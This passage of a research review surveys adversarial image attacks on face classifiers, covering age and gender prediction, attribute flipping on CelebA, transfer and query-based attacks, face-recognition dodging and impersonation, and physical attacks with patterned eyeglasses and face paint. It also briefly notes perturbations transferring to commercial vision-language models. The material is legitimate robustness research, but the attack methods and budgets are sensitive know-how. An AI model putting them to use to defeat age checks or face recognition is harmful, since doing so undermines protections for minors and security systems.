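The fast flipping attribute method needs no true label because it starts from the model's own prediction, right or wrong. The fast gradient sign method can also use the model's prediction in place of the true label, and Kurakin and colleagues recommend this in tests. A more important difference is the direction of the step. The CelebA networks were trained with a squared loss, (f(x) − y)², where y is +1 or −1. If a face labelled +1 scores 1.2, the fast gradient sign method raises the loss by pushing the score even higher, away from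 the zero at which the prediction changes, whereas the fast flipping attribute method always pushes the score toward zero.

Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, extended the method to a single network that scores all the attributes at once. They form a target t(x) by copying the network's current scores and replacing the one they want to flip with zero, then move the image towards that target:

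δ = −ε · ∇ₓ ½‖t(x) − f(x)‖²

In this formula, ε is only a step size. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but the sign is needed because the step has to lower this loss to bring the score closer to zero. The target discourages changes to the other attributes, although correlated ones may still flip.

In the 2018 comparison on networks with the squared loss, the fast flipping attribute method flipped 36.6% of correct answers and the fast gradient sign method flipped 23.0%, counting only images that remained very similar to the originals. The fast flipping attribute method also flipped more answers on softmax networks, where a score can't overshoot its label in this way, so direction doesn't fully explain its advantage. When Rozsa and colleagues iterated the attacks on those networks and dropped the similarity requirement, the fast gradient sign method flipped more answers,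 88.5% against 80.5%. The fast flipping attribute method's main strength there seems to be that it flips answers with less visible changes.

It can also correct mistakes. For nearly 73% of the training images that the separate networks had misclassified, Rozsa and colleagues found an imperceptible change that led to the right answer.

### Why do such small changes suffice?

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness to local linearity. Networks consist largely of parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train, so many tiny effects can add up as they do in the worked example. The success of a one-step attack supports this account, since the attack's derivation assumes linearity. The researchers also changed a picture of a digit by varying amounts along the gradient's sign and traced its class scores. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong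 answer persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which would be hard to explain if adversarial images were rare, isolated points.

Other measurements are evidence against a purely linear explanation. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient, where a linear approximation predicts that the loss will fall. Tramèr and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.13 between one-step and iterated perturbations on a standard network, although the two would be identical in a linear model. The benefit of a random start also depends on curvature.

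*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and this line crossed many of them, more than lines in random directions usually did. The paper concludes that this contradicts the linear explanation. That conclusion is too strong if it rests only on the number of pieces, because neighbouring pieces may have almost the same slope. The evidence overall suggests that one step can do a lot of damage because networks are roughly linear, and that many steps can do far more because networks are still somewhat curved.

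A second group of explanations is based on the number of dimensions. In some high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any region of reasonable size. If the images that a model misclassifies form such a region, most correctly classified images are close to a misclassified one. Dimension also seems to matter in the worked example, where the shift grows with the number of inputs.

But a larger number of inputs doesn't necessarily make a model more fragile. Suppose someone doubles the width and height of every picture by copying each pixel into four, and gives each copy a quarter of the original weight. The model then has four times as many inputs, but the attack shifts the log-odds by the same amount. Training can also change how fragile a model is without changing the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a digit network's error on fast gradient sign images from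 89.4% to 17.9% by including such images in its training. The number of inputs helps explain why a chosen perturbation has so much more effect than random noise, but it can't by itself explain why one model is more fragile than another.

Ilyas and colleagues trace the weakness to predictive patterns in the data that people don't use. In their two-class definition, the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature f is any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including one that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

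To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures so that a standard network assigned them to a wrong class, then labelled them with that class. An altered picture of a dog still looked like a dog but might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures classified unaltered, correctly labelled test pictures with good accuracy. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the classes. This also helps explain transfer, because separately trained networks are likely to learn the same patterns.

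The result of the second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is less certain. They built a training set designed to contain mainly robust features and reported that ordinary training on it produced a network fairly resistant to attack. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), the network had only 2.0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on adversarial images. They conclude that the set still contained fragile features.

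Crawford and colleagues also argue that predictive features explain only some adversarial images. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether images that fooled the original also changed the copies' average output. They called an image that didn't an "adversarial bug", because it exploited a quirk of one set of weights. Bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful images at small budgets, but at larger budgets most images relied on features that the copies shared.

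In one experiment, researchers randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images. After these changes, images from a standard attack kept the attacker's chosen label 95% of the time. Images computed not to fool other copies of the network returned to the original picture's label 86% of the time. This second kind of image is therefore likely to be less useful against a system that crops and aligns each face again, or against a network that the attacker doesn't have.

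These experiments used objects and digits, so applying their results to faces is an inference. The features that people use may also not be fully separate from those they don't. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns that people recognise. Liao noticed something similar on Adience, where some faces altered at budgets of 32/256 and 64/256 looked older or younger. This was Liao's own impression of a few pictures, and Liao did not test it with independent viewers.

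### Attacks without the weights

An attacker without the weights might compute the image on a public model for the same task, though the attack would be weaker. Tramèr and colleagues measured the difference on ImageNet. Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of unaltered pictures, 43.8% of least-likely-class images computed against Inception v4, and 69.6% of those computed against v3 itself. Much of the effect carried over from one network to the other, though the two designs are closely related.

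The strongest white-box attack may not be the best one for fooling other networks. Kurakin and colleagues found that images from many-step attacks transferred to other networks less well than images from one-step attacks. A many-step attack can fit its image too closely to the details of one network. Tramèr and colleagues found that a random start also reduced transfer.

The alternative is to query the target repeatedly. If it returns a confidence or similarity score, the attacker can alter the input slightly, measure how the score changes, and estimate the gradient from those changes. Doing this one pixel value at a time would take 154,588 queries for a single gradient of the picture in the worked example, so a practical attack has to use a rougher estimate.

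If the system returns only a decision, such as "match" or "no match", small changes to the image usually don't alter the decision, so this estimate fails. The decisions can still serve as labels for training a substitute model. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2017 attack by Papernot and colleagues that built its substitute from the target's outputs, without the original training data.

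## How much do adversarial images change age and gender predictions?

On Adience, one gradient step can reduce an age classifier's exact accuracy from 57% to the level of random guessing without changing any pixel value by more than 4/256. Liao measured this in 2018 on two networks, VGG16-Face and ResNet50-Face. Both had been trained to recognise people on VGGFace, a database of labelled faces, and Liao trained them further on Adience's eight age groups. Their accuracy on unaltered images was unremarkable for the period. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (2017) gives 64% as the best result for age at the time.

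### One step against two age classifiers

Liao used the randomised gradient sign step as a white-box attack, followed Adience's five-fold procedure and found these exact accuracies:

| Budget ε | VGG16-Face | ResNet50-Face |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.73% | 59.08% |
| 4/256 | 12.13% | 21.8% |
| 8/256 | 6.97% | 10.65% |
| 16/256 | 4.30% | 8.79% |
| 32/256 | 3.95% | 4.29% |

At 4/256, both networks do worse than the 28% accuracy of always answering "25–32", and VGG16-Face falls slightly below the 12.5% accuracy of random guessing. At 16/256, VGG16-Face is right about a third as often as random guessing would be. A model can score below chance because the attack pushes each image away from its correct group.

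At 4/256, VGG16-Face misclassified at least 79% of the faces it had classified correctly before the attack, and at 16/256 it misclassified at least 92%. For ResNet50-Face, the shares were at least 63% and 85%. These are minimums because the attack may also have corrected a few wrong predictions, which would hide some of the new errors.

Most of the accuracy loss occurs at the smallest budget tested. VGG16-Face lost 45 percentage points at 4/256 and only 8 more at a budget eight times as large. Liao tested nothing below 4/256, so the budget at which accuracy starts to fall is unknown.

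### How far the answers move

One-off accuracy counts an age prediction as correct if it falls in the right age group or a neighbouring one, so it allows mistaking a 32-year-old for someone of 38 but not for a child. At 16/256, the one-off accuracy of VGG16-Face was 13.90%, with 4.30% of predictions in the right group and 9.60% in a neighbouring one. The remaining 86.10% were at least two groups out. ResNet50-Face had a one-off accuracy of 26.30%, so 73.70% of its predictions were at least two groups out. Both models scored below the roughly 35% that random guessing would give on Adience.

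Liao doesn't report one-off accuracy for unaltered faces. Other models with similar exact accuracy have had one-off accuracy between about 85% and 95%, so errors of two or more age groups are normally uncommon. An error of two groups is at least 6 years for a toddler and at least 12 years for anyone aged 25 or over.

Neighbouring age groups look alike, which is a likely reason the errors were large even though the attack did not aim for distant groups. A change that removes the evidence for "25–32" also removes much of the evidence for "15–20" and "38–43". The loss that Liao used also treats the eight groups as unrelated classes, so it does not favour small age errors over large ones.

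Liao gives four examples of changed age predictions from ResNet50-Face. At 8/256, the model moved a child from the 4–6 group to the 15–20 group, and at 16/256 it moved an adult from 25–32 to 48–53. At 32/256 it placed another adult aged 25–32 in the 4–6 group, and at 64/256 it placed a child aged 0–2 in the 60-and-over group. Liao picked these examples to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how often such changes occur.

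### Images computed on a different network

Before applying any defence, Liao also computed adversarial images on one network and tested them on another. The first and fourth rows below repeat the white-box results for comparison.

| Network used to compute the images | Network tested | Budget ε | Exact accuracy | One-off accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16-Face | VGG16-Face | 16/256 | 4.30% | 13.90% |
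| VGG16-Face | ResNet50-Face | 16/256 | 16.25% | 36.16% |
| VGG16-Face | InceptionV3 | 16/256 | 14.49% | 45.01% |
| ResNet50-Face | ResNet50-Face | 16/256 | 8.79% | 26.30% |
| ResNet50-Face | VGG16-Face | 16/256 | 35.39% | 66.99% |
| ResNet50-Face | InceptionV3 | 16/256 | 23.03% | 58.81% |
| ResNet101 | VGG16-Face | 16/256 | 31.29% | 62.61% |
| ResNet101 | ResNet50-Face | 16/256 | 22.59% | 47.57% |
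| InceptionResNetV2 | VGG16-Face | 32/256 | 37.74% | 62.48% |
| InceptionResNetV2 | ResNet50-Face | 32/256 | 40.23% | 71.09% |

Between the two main networks, adversarial images transferred much better from VGG16-Face to ResNet50-Face than the reverse. Images from VGG16-Face lowered ResNet50-Face's accuracy by 43 percentage points, 85% of the drop caused by ResNet50-Face's own adversarial images. Images from ResNet50-Face lowered VGG16-Face's accuracy by 21 points, 41% of the drop caused by VGG16-Face's own images. The source network seems to matter, because VGG16-Face's images were also more damaging to InceptionV3, which correctly classified 14.49% of them and 23.03% of those from ResNet50-Face.

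Similarity of design may also matter. Images from ResNet101 did more harm to ResNet50-Face, a smaller network of the same family, than to VGG16-Face. There are too few networks to separate the two explanations.

Images from InceptionResNetV2 transferred so poorly at 16/256 that Liao doubled the budget to get a clear effect. Liao didn't test random noise of the same size, but the weak effect of these images at 16/256 helps to rule out the possibility that any perturbation of that size spoils a photograph enough to confuse an age classifier. The losses in the other results must therefore depend on which pixel values were raised and which were lowered.

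Adversarial images made using a different model also caused smaller age errors. When VGG16-Face misclassified images made using that same model, about 90% of its wrong answers were at least two age groups away from the correct one. When the images were made using ResNet50-Face, about half of its wrong answers were that far off.

These attacks would probably work less well on a commercial age model. All of the age networks here were trained on Adience, so the network used to generate the images had the same kind of training photographs and the same eight age groups as its target. A commercial model may have been trained on different photographs and may return an age in years rather than one of eight age groups.

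### What a single step leaves untested

A one-step attack can prove that a model is fragile, but a model that withstands it may still fail against a stronger one. The 12.13% accuracy of VGG16-Face at 4/256 is therefore an upper limit on its robust accuracy at that budget. Liao notes that more elaborate attacks often reach a 100% success rate with less than 4/256 of distortion, and leaves them to future work.

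For the same reason, the table doesn't show that ResNet50-Face is the more robust network. It kept 21.8% accuracy at 4/256, against 12.13% for VGG16-Face, but its loss may curve more, which would weaken a one-step attack. At 32/256, the two networks had almost equal accuracy.

Liao's figures also don't show how often the attack would change the result of an age check. The attack moved faces out of the correct age group, whether to an older or a younger one, and the paper doesn't break down the results by age group. An attacker who wanted a 13-year-old to pass as an adult would aim for an older group, and might succeed more or less often than the overall error rate suggests.

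### Gender, youth and 38 other attributes

Liao attacked only age classifiers, although Adience has gender labels too. For gender, the most detailed results come from Rozsa and colleagues' experiments on CelebA. They took 1,000 random training photographs and tried to change the networks' predictions on all 40 attributes, for a total of 40,000 decisions per set of networks. They counted a change as adversarial only if the altered picture scored at least 0.95 for similarity to the original, using a measure that aligns the two pictures and compares their structure. Identical pictures score 1.

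The table gives the share of correct answers that they flipped under this rule. The line search uses a single gradient, while the iterated version recomputes the gradient after every small step.

| Networks | Attack | Line search | Iterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 separate, squared loss | Fast gradient sign | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| 40 separate, squared loss | Fast flipping attribute | 36.6% | 59.7% |
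| 40 separate, softmax | Fast gradient sign | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| 40 separate, softmax | Fast flipping attribute | 57.2% | 78.4% |
| One network for all 40 | Fast flipping attribute | 44.0% | 73.8% |

Iterating raised the success rate by 17 to 35 percentage points. The attributes were yes-or-no and size was measured differently, so the size of the gain can't be applied to Adience. But it is direct evidence that a face classifier can seem much less fragile than it is when tested only with attacks limited to one direction.

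The single network for all 40 attributes had a slightly lower error rate on the ordinary photographs in CelebA's test set than the separate networks with squared loss (9.06% against 9.20%), but its correct predictions were easier to change with adversarial images.

The averages in the table combine attributes with very different success rates. In their 2016 experiments with separate networks, Rozsa and colleagues could flip "Young" and "Big Nose" for most photographs, but could not flip "Wavy Hair" or "Wearing Necklace" for any. One of their illustrations shows a young person classified as "old" after an imperceptible change to the image. They show the result for "Male" in a chart but don't state a rate in the text, and the averages in the table are not success rates for gender.

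In the 2018 experiments, Rozsa and colleagues could flip almost every attribute on the single network that scored all 40. This suggests that hair and jewellery are not inherently harder to flip than age, and the resistance of "Wearing Necklace" seems to be specific to one set of networks.

### Attributes that change together

An attacker who flips one attribute may unintentionally change others. This was rare among the separate networks, since each had learned its own task. However, 26% of the images that flipped the "Goatee" prediction also flipped the "No Beard" network's prediction, and images that flipped "Young" sometimes changed "Attractive".

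Such side effects were much more common in the single network. Images computed to flip "Goatee", "Mustache" or "Sideburns" changed "No Beard" more than 70% of the time. The reverse did not hold, which makes sense because a face with a goatee must have a beard, but not vice versa. Images that flipped "Young", "Chubby" or "Receding Hairline" changed "Attractive" more than half the time. One perturbation that removed the prediction "Wearing Lipstick" from a woman's photograph also removed the predictions "Heavy Makeup" and "Attractive", although the picture looked the same.

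The iterated attack changed related attributes more often than the line search did, even though its perturbations were less visible. Rozsa and colleagues take these changes as a sign that the network had learned the correlations between attributes. A second attribute from the same network is therefore a poor check on the first. If an attack makes the model predict an older age for a boy, it may also make the model predict facial hair that isn't there, and the two predictions will appear to confirm each other.

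### Mistakes that a small change corrects

Rozsa and colleagues call a photograph a natural adversarial image if a network misclassifies it but would classify it correctly after an imperceptible change. In one of their examples, the gender network classified a man as a woman until they altered the picture very slightly.

The fast flipping attribute method corrected 2,753 of the separate networks' 3,790 wrong predictions, a success rate of nearly 73%. Each prediction concerns one attribute, so a single photograph can be counted several times. On the single network for all attributes, the method corrected 95.0% of 2,712 wrong predictions.

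For the separate networks, perturbations flipped 72.6% of wrong answers and 36.6% of right ones. This may be because networks tend to be less sure when they are wrong, so a smaller change is enough to flip the answer. Each attribute also has only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer corrects it. An age classifier with eight groups has seven wrong answers for each face, and a small change could easily replace one wrong answer with another. The 72.6% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many of Adience's misclassified faces a perturbation could correct.

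The method also can't repair a classifier in use, because it flips correct answers as well as wrong ones, and nobody using the system knows which are wrong. If it were applied to every photograph, it would spoil far more answers than it fixed, because there were almost ten times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

Further training corrected just over a third of the networks' natural adversarial answers, which are wrong answers that a tiny change to the picture would correct. Rozsa and colleagues compared networks after two passes through the training data with the same networks at the end of training. At the earlier stage they found 2,918 natural adversarial answers, all on training photographs that the networks had already seen with the correct labels. By the end, the networks got 1,048 of these right, but 1,639 were still natural adversarial. Over the same period, the average error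 on the test set fell only from 9.78% to 9.20%.

### Does the altered face still look the same age?

A classifier's new answer is a mistake only if the old label is still right. For age, that depends on whether the label means actual or apparent age. Editing a photograph can't change how old the person was when it was taken, which is what an age check is supposed to establish. But Adience's labels are annotators' judgments. If an alteration makes a two-year-old look elderly to everyone, a model that predicts "60 and over" is correct about apparent age.

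Liao's impression that altered faces looked older or younger rests on two of the four printed examples, the toddler at 64/256 and the adult at 32/256. In both cases, the impression matched the direction of the model's error. But Liao knew which age group the network had chosen, and no independent viewers checked the impression.

A dispute about other kinds of adversarial image shows how much such knowledge can matter. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people reliably anticipated the labels machines gave to images designed to fool them, including patterns resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the short list of answers people could choose from. When those factors were controlled, agreement between people and networks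 dropped to near chance.

The most careful test with small perturbations used objects and animals. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two versions of the same photograph with no time limit. One version was perturbed towards "cat", for example, and the other towards "truck". Participants had to choose the more cat-like picture, but the photograph might show an omelette, so neither answer was correct. About 390 people took part in this version of the experiment.

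When each pixel value could change by at most 2 levels out of 255, people chose the picture the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to compute the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. The effect on people grew with the size of the allowed change, but averaged only about 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across limits from 2 to 16 levels. It was consistent enough to rule out coincidence, and it reversed when Veerabadran and colleagues asked about the other class.

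The same researchers also asked people to name what a single altered picture showed. Even at 16 levels, they made relatively few mistakes. People can therefore usually still identify objects at perturbation sizes where the accuracy of Liao's classifiers had already dropped sharply.

Larger changes and shorter viewing times have more effect. In another experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, people briefly saw pictures with perturbations of up to 32 levels. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the same perturbation was upside down. Without the time limit, the error rate for cats and dogs was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the inverted one. The researchers accept that some of this effect may come from the perturbation covering useful parts of the picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) also found that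 people were less accurate on briefly shown adversarial images.

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), researchers modelled the responses of face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys and used the model to alter photographs of human faces so that people would be more likely to see them as monkeys. This changed people's answers in more than half of cases. Images made using an ordinary neural network were generally ineffective. Veerabadran and colleagues note that the successful changes were not subtle, and that an observer could have guessed how other people would respond to them.

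People and networks may respond to similar patterns when judging gender. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* describes an experiment in which people and VGG-Face, a recognition network retrained to classify gender, judged the same gender-neutral face under many random noise patterns. Averaging the patterns that led to "male" and to "female" answers showed that the people and the network relied on similar information. Because the experiment used random noise on a deliberately ambiguous face, it doesn't establish that a perturbation computed to fool a network would change how people see a clearly male or female face.

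None of these experiments asked people to judge age, which might be easier to shift than their judgment of whether a picture shows a cat or a truck. Age is continuous, and a slightly deeper shadow under the eyes could add a few years to a viewer's estimate without making the picture look altered. A suitable test would show viewers two versions of one face, with perturbations of equal size towards "older" and "younger", and ask which person looks older without revealing the model's answers.

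Altering a photograph can make the face look older when another network redraws it. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) describes attacks on networks that restore damaged photographs of faces. The attacks altered the input so that an age classifier would put the restored face in its oldest group, 70 and over. In selected examples from GFPGAN, one of the restoration networks, the restored faces had features such as wrinkles. An age classifier that labels such a face as old is correct about the restored picture, so the error is in the restoration.

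### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies measure how far gradient-based attacks change age or gender predictions, and the closest ones are incomplete. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) attacked a network that estimates age in years, using one-step and iterated methods on 1,200 photographs. It limited the attacks to changing each estimate by at most four years and measured how well a detector could spot them, so it does not show how large an error an unrestricted attack could cause.

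*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) attacked classifiers of CelebA attributes with a budget of 0.18. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is about 46 brightness levels out of 255, more than eleven times Liao's smallest budget. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) trained classifiers, including one for gender, with adversarial perturbations to make them fairer. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) applied one-step and iterated attacks to a classifier of ethnicity.

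Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are vulnerable to this kind of attack. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, computed perturbations of 8/255 on public image models and found that they transferred to commercial systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In their largest test on portraits, however, they asked four models to name celebrities, not to judge age or gender. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) perturbed CelebA photographs to stop such models from answering personal questions, but its ten questions cover matters such as income, health and religion. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) tested vision-language models on age, but used digitally added features such as facial hair instead of gradient-based perturbations.

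## How do adversarial images change face recognition decisions?

An attacker who has a recognition model's weights and controls the image file can often reverse the model's decision by changing each pixel value by one or two brightness levels out of 255. Attacks on real faces in front of a camera are much less reliable. In a 2026 experiment, a pattern caused errors in about three quarters of comparisons when an image generator drew it onto photographs, but in only a fifth when people wore it as face paint.

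### Attacks on image files

In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared 15 recognition models on pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set. They altered one photograph in each pair until the model rejected a same-person pair (dodging) or accepted a different-person pair (impersonation). The attack had full access to the weights and took 20 gradient steps. For each pair, they searched for the smallest budget that worked. The table gives the median of these budgets for eight of the models, in brightness levels out of 255. At the median budget, the attack succeeds on half of the pairs. The thresholds are cosine similarities, converted from the squared distances in the paper.

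| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Threshold | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| CosFace | 98.7% | 0.25 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 0.28 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| MobileNet | 99.4% | 0.16 | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5% | 0.19 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ResNet50 | 99.7% | 0.19 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Softmax-IR | 99.6% | 0.34 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| CosFace-IR | 99.7% | 0.22 | 1.78 | 1.09 |

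The median change needed was below 2 levels for all 15 models and both goals. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so an attacker would need a change of 1 or 2 levels. The smallest budget in Liao's tests on age classifiers was 4/256, at least twice as large.

High accuracy on ordinary photographs gives a face recognition model little protection against adversarial images. ArcFace and ShuffleNetV1, a much smaller network, are equally accurate on LFW, but impersonation required a median change of 1.20 levels against ArcFace and 0.77 against ShuffleNetV1.

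Yang and colleagues conclude that a network's architecture affects its robustness more than its training loss does. For this attack, their results support that conclusion only for dodging. Among eight models with the CosFace loss but different architectures, median dodging scores range from 1.17 to 1.78 levels. Among five with the same architecture but different losses, they range from 1.41 to 1.78. For impersonation, the medians vary more across losses (0.92 to 1.41) than across architectures (0.77 to 1.09).

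Recognition models seem to cope better with changes that resemble natural variation in a face than with these perturbations, which look like faint noise. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) altered the internal code from which a generator network produces a face. A search over such changes eventually fooled each of three models on all 5,000 faces, but only 3 of the successful changes for ArcFace, and 10 and 13 for two versions of FaceNet, were small enough to keep the face recognisable as the same person. In another attack, ArcFace's accuracy under attack fell from 98.3% to 4.1% as the allowed change grew. Part of that fall may not be due to recognition errors, because larger changes can turn the face into somebody else's.

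### Why the threshold and the pair matter

In *RobFR*, the median change needed for impersonation was smaller than for dodging in 14 of the 15 models, all except FaceNet. Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that impersonation is harder. That may be true of their attacks made without access to the model's weights, but it contradicts these medians.

The choice of threshold probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues gave each model the threshold that made it most accurate on LFW. That choice treats false matches and false non-matches as equally bad, and a model that is 99.5% accurate still makes an error in about 1 in 200 comparisons. An operator who can accept only one false match in 100,000 needs a stricter threshold, which would make dodging easier and impersonation harder. The table's medians for dodging and impersonation would move in opposite directions, and for some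 models their order could reverse.

Thresholds from different models aren't directly comparable, because scores are distributed differently in each model. AM-IR, one model in the benchmark, has a threshold of 0.46, which is higher than FaceNet's, yet impersonation against it took a smaller change than dodging.

The size of the change an attack needs also depends on which two faces are compared. If Anna's phone unlocks at a similarity score of 0.50 and her sister scores 0.47 against Anna's stored photograph, her sister needs to gain only 0.03, far less than a stranger would. A benchmark that averages over many pairs doesn't measure how well an attack works for someone who can choose a lookalike as the target. Dodging also takes a much smaller change when a person's new photograph barely matches the stored one than when the two match closely.

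### Patterned eyeglass frames

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tested two ways of computing patterns for eyeglass frames. Their 2016 method adjusts the colours of the frames directly. Their later method trains a generator network to produce frames that fool the recognition network and resemble real designs.

The four target networks were simpler than a modern recognition system. Each assigned a probability to every person on a fixed list of either 10 or 143 people, including the wearers. Two used features from VGG, a large recognition network, and two used features from OpenFace, a compact one based on FaceNet's design. Dodging meant making the network's top choice anyone except the wearer.

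Three of the researchers wore the frames and stood at a fixed distance from the camera, with neutral expressions, in a room with controlled lighting. In one set of tests they moved their heads through an average of about 13 degrees up and down and 17 degrees from side to side. In another they kept still while the light varied from as dim as a corridor to as bright as a shop. The table shows the average share of video frames in which the attack worked.

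| Test | 2016 method | Later method |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging, moving head | 67% | 97% |
| Impersonation, moving head | 31% | 68% |
| Dodging, changing light | not formally tested | 96% |
| Impersonation, changing light | not formally tested | 61% |

For dodging, the 2016 method worked in 67% of frames on average, but the rate was about 95% for two wearers and 9% for the third. The later method worked in at least 94% of frames for each wearer. With only three wearers, one unusual face can change the average a great deal.

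The impersonation rates are higher than first attempts would give, because the researchers chose another target at random whenever an impersonation failed. They went through 22 targets to obtain results for 12 combinations of wearer and network, and the 68% average covers only the last target for each combination. If the ten abandoned targets count as complete failures, the average drops to about 37%. One of the 12 final impersonations succeeded in only 3% of frames. A confidence threshold would have stopped 4 of the 12 altogether, because none of their frames reached the level that the researchers had set for accepting a match.

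Printing caused many of the failures. A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and most of the abandoned impersonations needed colours too extreme to print. Lighting was also a problem. When the researchers left lighting changes out of the computation, one wearer's average dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%, although with so few tests the difference was only marginally significant.

The effect of pose depended on the network. Turning the head by 10 degrees in any direction roughly halved the odds of success against the VGG networks, but tilting it up or down by 10 degrees about tripled the odds of success against the OpenFace networks. Nobody varied their distance from the camera or walked past it, so these results don't show how well the frames would work in a corridor or on a street.

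Some of the errors would have happened without an attack. When the researchers digitally added ordinary eyeglass frames to photographs, the networks misidentified the person in 3% to 22% of cases. The 143-person OpenFace network had the highest rate, and it was also the least accurate on faces without added glasses.

The researchers also tested whether people would notice anything odd about the eyeglass frames. They showed pictures of frames to 301 people online, who judged 61% of the real designs to be real, compared with 47% of the later method's designs and between 31% and 34% of the 2016 method's. These were flat pictures of frames, and people might judge glasses on a face differently.

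An adversarial pattern doesn't have to be designed for a specific person. In a digital test, researchers used photographs of 100 people to compute ten eyeglass frame designs. With at least one of these designs, 92% of the remaining people could dodge recognition by one large network, and 94% could dodge recognition by the other. The researchers didn't repeat the test with real glasses.

AdvHat, one of the earlier physical attacks that *Adversarial Camouflage* cites, uses a printed sticker on a hat to attack ArcFace, which is closer to current systems than the targets of previous attacks. To defeat ArcFace, Komkov and Petiushko's sticker has to push the similarity between the wearer's face and her stored photograph below a threshold. Against a network that chooses from a fixed list of names, it would be enough to make another name more probable than hers.

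### Painted faces, simulated and real

*Adversarial Camouflage* tests face paint against ten recognition networks. Seven are convolutional, including two versions of FaceNet and several sizes of IResNet, the type of network that ArcFace commonly uses. The other three, SwinFace, TransFace and EdgeFace, use transformers, a newer design. The attack adjusts a few numbers that describe a simple geometric pattern to find one pattern that works on every face.

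The researchers first had GPT-5.2 draw the patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people. They then painted three patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances. The table shows how often each network still recognised two photographs as the same person. The first two columns of figures are for the pattern that did best in simulation, and the last is for a random pattern on real faces.

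| Network | Best pattern, drawn by GPT-5.2 | Best pattern, worn | Random pattern, worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | 3.5% | 55.3% | 90.0% |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 16.2% | 48.7% | 90.8% |
| IResNet50, synthetic faces (SFace) | 4.1% | 68.0% | 90.2% |
| IResNet50, synthetic faces (IDiff-Face) | 36.5% | 78.7% | 90.7% |
| IResNet18 | 16.8% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| IResNet50 | 31.0% | 80.1% | 95.7% |
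| IResNet100 | 11.7% | 95.0% | 98.4% |
| SwinFace | 48.7% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| TransFace | 49.7% | 90.7% | 97.1% |
| EdgeFace | 44.2% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| Average | 26.2% | 80.2% | 94.9% |

Without paint, the networks recognised the volunteers 99.5% of the time on average. The random pattern lowered this rate by about 5 percentage points and the computed pattern by about 19, so most of the computed pattern's effect came from the computation. But four of the ten networks still recognised more than 94% of the painted pairs.

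The simulation greatly overestimated the attack's effect, by amounts that varied widely between networks. IResNet100 recognised 12% of the simulated pairs and 95% of the real ones. It was the third most vulnerable of the ten networks in simulation but the second most resistant on real faces. The paper says that the simulation generally preserves the ranking of patterns and models. Its figures support this for the patterns, but not for IResNet100 or IResNet18.

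It is unclear why the gap is so large. When GPT-5.2 redrew photographs without a pattern, every network still recognised at least 98% of the pairs, so redrawing a face doesn't by itself prevent recognition. But GPT-5.2 may change the face more when it also adds a pattern. The volunteers' photographs were also easy to match, since the researchers took them all on the same day, in good quality and under consistent light.

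The results also depend on the threshold, which the researchers set for each network using the volunteers' unpainted photographs from the same day. The paint moved many same-person scores towards the threshold without pushing them below it. A search of a very large database would need a stricter threshold and would probably miss more of the painted faces. Several volunteers reported that their phones wouldn't unlock while they were wearing a computed pattern, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't test this systematically.

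This experiment covers only dodging. *Adversarial Camouflage* also describes AT3D, which uses 3D-printed surfaces worn on the face, and ProjAttacker (2025), which projects light onto the face. AT3D can evade recognition and anti-spoofing checks, but it needs specialised printing and a precise fit. ProjAttacker needs a projector and controlled lighting.

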